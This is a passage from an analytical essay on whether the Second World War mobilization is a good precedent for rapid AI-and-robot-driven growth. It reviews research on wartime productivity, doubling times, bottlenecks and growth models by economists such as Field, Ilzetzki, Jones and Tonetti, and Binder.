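Economists do not appear to have answered Shulman's wartime comparison in print, so the relevant objections come from research on the war or on AI and economic growth in general. Many economists doubt that AI could speed up growth dramatically, as Clancy and Besiroglu observe in *The Great Inflection*. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that economists' usual first response to the idea of 30 percent annual growth is "no way".

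Rockoff comes closest to discussing this kind of comparison, though he writes about renewable energy. He accepts Field's finding that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, and thinks this makes the war a better precedent for converting the economy away from fossil fuels. His reasoning, which also supports Shulman's argument, is that a country could do something similar again if the wartime conversion was no miracle.

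### Output soared while productivity fell

Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined input of labor and capital, so it falls when output grows more slowly than inputs. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) calculates that it rose by 3.05 percent a year in American manufacturing from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Field finds that the fall was steepest during the war, at 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945.

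Field gives capital a weight of 0.3 and labor a weight of 0.7:

productivity growth = output growth − (0.3 × capital growth) − (0.7 × labor growth)

Manufacturing capital, including government-owned plant, grew by 6.75 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. With a weight of 0.3 on capital, that alone should have raised output by about 2 percent a year. Field's figures imply that capital per hour of work rose by about 5 percent a year, yet output per hour hardly grew.

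Field trusts the comparison of 1941 with 1948 most, because both were peacetime years. The wartime figures are less certain, because the government controlled prices and was the only buyer of most weapons. They imply that productivity fell by about 10 percent from 1941 to 1944 and by another 9 percent in 1945, when the government was canceling orders. The fall to 1944 is therefore the better guide to how much mobilization reduced productivity.

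Field mainly blames the sudden change of products. Manufacturers also went from a surplus of most things in 1941 to shortages in 1942, so they hoarded materials and stopped work when something ran out. The war also cut supplies of natural rubber and of petroleum for refineries in the Northeast. Field (2017) finds in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that productivity did rise in railroads, electric and gas utilities, and wholesale and retail trade. Those industries got little new capital during the war, but they went on doing much the same work.

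### Why cheaper bombers do not settle the matter

Field's finding seems to conflict with the well-documented fall in the cost of wartime ships and aircraft. Economists call it learning by doing when a producer's cost or labor per unit falls as it makes more of the same product.

To show how both can be true, Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at falling cost, stops to install new machine tools, and then builds the larger B-29 at a much higher cost, which then falls too. Costs would be falling at almost any moment except during the changeover. Whether the economy had become more productive would depend on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth.

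The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average. It flew farther, carried more and had a pressurized cabin and a computerized system for aiming its guns. If it was worth three B-24s, the price of bombing capacity had not risen, but if it was worth two, the price had risen by half. There was no market in which buyers could show which was right. Some of the evidence for a productivity miracle was therefore an assumption. Commerce Department economists assumed that munitions prices were flat, and by 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production consisted of hours worked multiplied by mostly optimistic guesses about productivity.

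The economist Robert Gordon disagrees, and in his 2016 history of American growth, which Field quotes at length, he called the case for a wartime "economic miracle" overwhelming. He argued that factories kept what they had learned after the war because "people do not forget". By his figures, economy-wide productivity grew 3.4 percent a year in the 1940s, compared with 1.8 percent in the 1930s. Field objects that productivity moves with the business cycle and that 1940 was not a peak. He also thinks most of the learning applied only to products that factories soon stopped making. Field agrees that productivity rose outside manufacturing, so the two are partly measuring different things.

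The best evidence for Gordon's side comes from aircraft plants. Older studies of learning by doing found that plants with more experience were more productive, but the government may have given more orders to plants that were already good. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used records from 61 plants making 83 aircraft models. To address this problem, he predicted demand on each production line from the output of other lines making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters. Demand for each type depended largely on military strategy, not on how efficient any one plant was.

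Ilzetzki found that each extra 1 percent of demand raised a production line's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that started the war closer to capacity. Those plants found better production methods, sent more work to suppliers and did more to limit absenteeism. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Ilzetzki 2024) has the same main result. Across the industry, hours worked and floor space both grew to about 2.5 times their January 1942 levels by the wartime peak, while the number of aircraft grew to 3.5 times its level.

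This is good evidence that factories under pressure get better at making a given product. It does not refute Field, because Ilzetzki compares production lines and does not estimate productivity across manufacturing. His records also begin in 1942, leave out the work of the modification centers, and measure capital by floor space, which misses much of the cost of new machinery.

One of Ilzetzki's figures supports Shulman's argument in a different way. Even at its busiest, in late 1942, the median airframe plant used only 52 percent of the hours it could have worked with a crew the size of its full first shift on duty around the clock. Robots working day and night could have produced nearly twice as much from the same floor space, if parts and materials had kept up.

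### What lower productivity does to doubling times

Field's finding does not dispute the speed of the wartime build-up. Aircraft output rose enormously even though manufacturing productivity fell, because the country put in far more labor and capital. Inefficiency would not stop a government or company that only wants a great many robots quickly and does not mind the expense.

Inefficiency matters more once robots and factories have to build more robots and factories, because lower output in one round leaves fewer of them to produce the next. Forethought's estimate of the doubling time depends on how much a stock of capital produces each year, so lower productivity lengthens it.

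Suppose a stock of robots and factories would normally double in 12 months. If its productivity were 10.5 percent lower, which is about how much American manufacturing productivity fell from 1941 to 1944, doubling would take 12 ÷ 0.895 = 13.4 months. After five years, the stock would be about 22 times its original size instead of 32 times.

This delay is meaningful, but growth would still be extremely fast. The loss should shrink once producers settle on a design. Ford, for example, recovered from its change to the Model A and had sold a million by February 1929.

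AI-run companies might not settle on a design, though. Shulman expects AI to keep improving robots and the machines that make them, and a major redesign can require new tools and another costly changeover. A company could wait and make several improvements at once, as the Army Air Forces learned to do with bombers, but in the meantime it would be building robots it already knew how to improve.

### Moving machines, and who gives the orders

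Military demand lowered productivity in later build-ups as well as in the Second World War. According to Field, Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro (1998) examined the build-ups for Korea, for Vietnam and under President Reagan, and concluded that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after each jump in defense spending.

One likely reason is that equipment specialized for one industry may be worth little in another. In a later study, *Displaced Capital* (2001), Ramey and Shapiro followed equipment from aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s. It sold for much less than the cost of replacing it, even after they allowed for its age, and the discount was greater for more specialized equipment. Other aerospace companies paid more than outsiders did.

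Car makers went through an extreme version of this in 1942, when they sent half-finished assemblies and many specialized tools and dies to be melted down. A switch to robots could also destroy a lot of useful equipment. The discount on used equipment might be smaller than it was in aerospace, where plants were selling into a shrinking industry, because robot makers would be competing for anything they could use. If robots were profitable enough, owners would accept the loss, but they and everyone else would then need new machines to replace the ones they had scrapped.

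In the war, officials decided who got those machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), Damon Binder argues that investors would instead get machinery and construction workers by outbidding other buyers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and owners of idle factories would restart them. Binder is a physicist by training and works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Shulman was advising in 2023.

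High prices would discourage hoarding better than wartime controls did. A company that has to pay the full price for scarce aluminum has good reason not to hoard it, whereas a wartime producer on a cost-plus contract could pass the cost on to the government. But high prices would not force car makers to stop making cars, the way the government did in 1942.

A very large share of output would also have to shift from consumption to investment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, by Binder's figures, and he calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. During World War II, government purchases rose from 9 percent of GDP to 44 percent, a shift of similar size, but it took taxes, borrowing and rationing. The shift was also made easier by the large amount of slack in the economy. Unemployment was 10.9 percent in May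 1940, and Rockoff finds that real consumer spending was higher in every year of the war than in 1940.

Shulman replies that people save little when investments return 2 percent a year and would save much more if they returned 100 percent. Those who did save would soon have far more to reinvest. That is plausible, but the war doesn't test it, because the government capped profit margins on aircraft, and Ilzetzki notes that most manufacturers earned lower margins than before or after the war. We still don't know how fast industry would expand for enormous profits.

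### Weak links

The objection Shulman hears most from economists is that the industries AI fails to speed up would limit overall growth. As farming became more productive, food got cheaper and farming shrank as a share of the economy, while services that improved slowly, such as education and health care, took a growing share. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As a fast-improving industry's share of the economy shrinks, its progress adds less to overall growth.

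Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes a version of this argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he writes, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve the drugs. He guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Most of his examples concern government and services, which matter much more for GDP than for how fast factories can make robots. He also mentions energy, which matters for both.

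Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, put the idea into a formal model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

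(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI makes all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, infinitely productive. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, GDP rises by only about 18 percent. The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the historical rate for private business, and average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They estimated which tasks companies had automated each year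 by asking ChatGPT, a method they describe as a "heroic measurement".

Dominic Coey replies in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that Jones and Tonetti let new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern. He argues that companies would instead aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. He also suggests treating AI systems as a growing supply of digital workers, which would ease the model's main limit, the slow growth of human labor. He has not built such a model, and admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building one.

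### Shulman's replies and Binder's model

Shulman answered economists' objections when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2024, before Jones and Tonetti's paper appeared. He thinks many economists unknowingly reject his premise that AI can learn any job people can. They say that a company with unlimited AI researchers would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs, but people can learn those jobs, so under his premise AI could too.

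He also argues that a small bottleneck cannot prevent a large expansion. Suppose AI can't improve 1 percent of the economy, and that part eventually makes up 99 percent of spending. By then, he says, everything else might have grown a thousandfold, and people would be vastly richer. Growth would stay low only if people cared almost exclusively about things AI could not make more of, such as time with the original *Mona Lisa*.

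Shulman takes time more seriously than other bottlenecks. Adding workers or equipment doesn't speed up every process, and a factory may have to wait for a crystal to grow or for metal to cool. He answers that companies can run many experiments at once and replace others with simulations, and he had not found a process slow enough to stop fast growth. Testing robot hands for wear is a reasonable candidate for such a process, because engineers could test thousands at once but could not fit five years of ordinary use into a week without making the test less realistic.

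Shulman thought a skeptic might argue for a doubling time of one, two or even four years if robots turned out to be near their physical limits already, but he considered that a difficult case to make. Doubling every four years would still be very fast by historical standards, but the stock would grow less than sixfold in a decade.

Binder offers the most detailed calculation on Shulman's side. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work, and calculates the fastest the whole system could grow using 2017 methods. Output doubles about once a year, or in "well under two years" after allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of what the system produces. Replacing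 fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

Binder replies to the weak-link objection that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. Jones and Tonetti consider the same case, with 5 percent of tasks left to people. Their formula gives a gain of only about 3.6 times when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move. The AI-directed labor Shulman describes would make moving easier, since an AI could tell an accountant how to wire a building, but more workers can't make up for a missing machine tool.

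The two sides mostly agree that growth would be explosive if machines could do everything. Jones and Tonetti get this result when they assume that machines eventually take over every task. The two sides disagree about whether AI and robots will soon be able to do every task needed to make more machines. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from past automation, when people always remained essential for some tasks. Shulman and Binder assume AI that can do all human mental work and conclude that capable robots will follow. Binder adds that industry can grow without machines replacing doctors or babysitters, so human services could hold back GDP while factories multiplied.

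Even on Binder's assumptions, growth would start slowly. He modeled the build-out separately with 71 broader sectors and found that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, and machine tools would be scarce. Annual robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, far below the billion that Shulman suggested car factories could make. Binder assumes no new technology, so better AI might speed this up. But his tables describe industries doing familiar work, and Field's research suggests that productivity would fall while they learned unfamiliar work.
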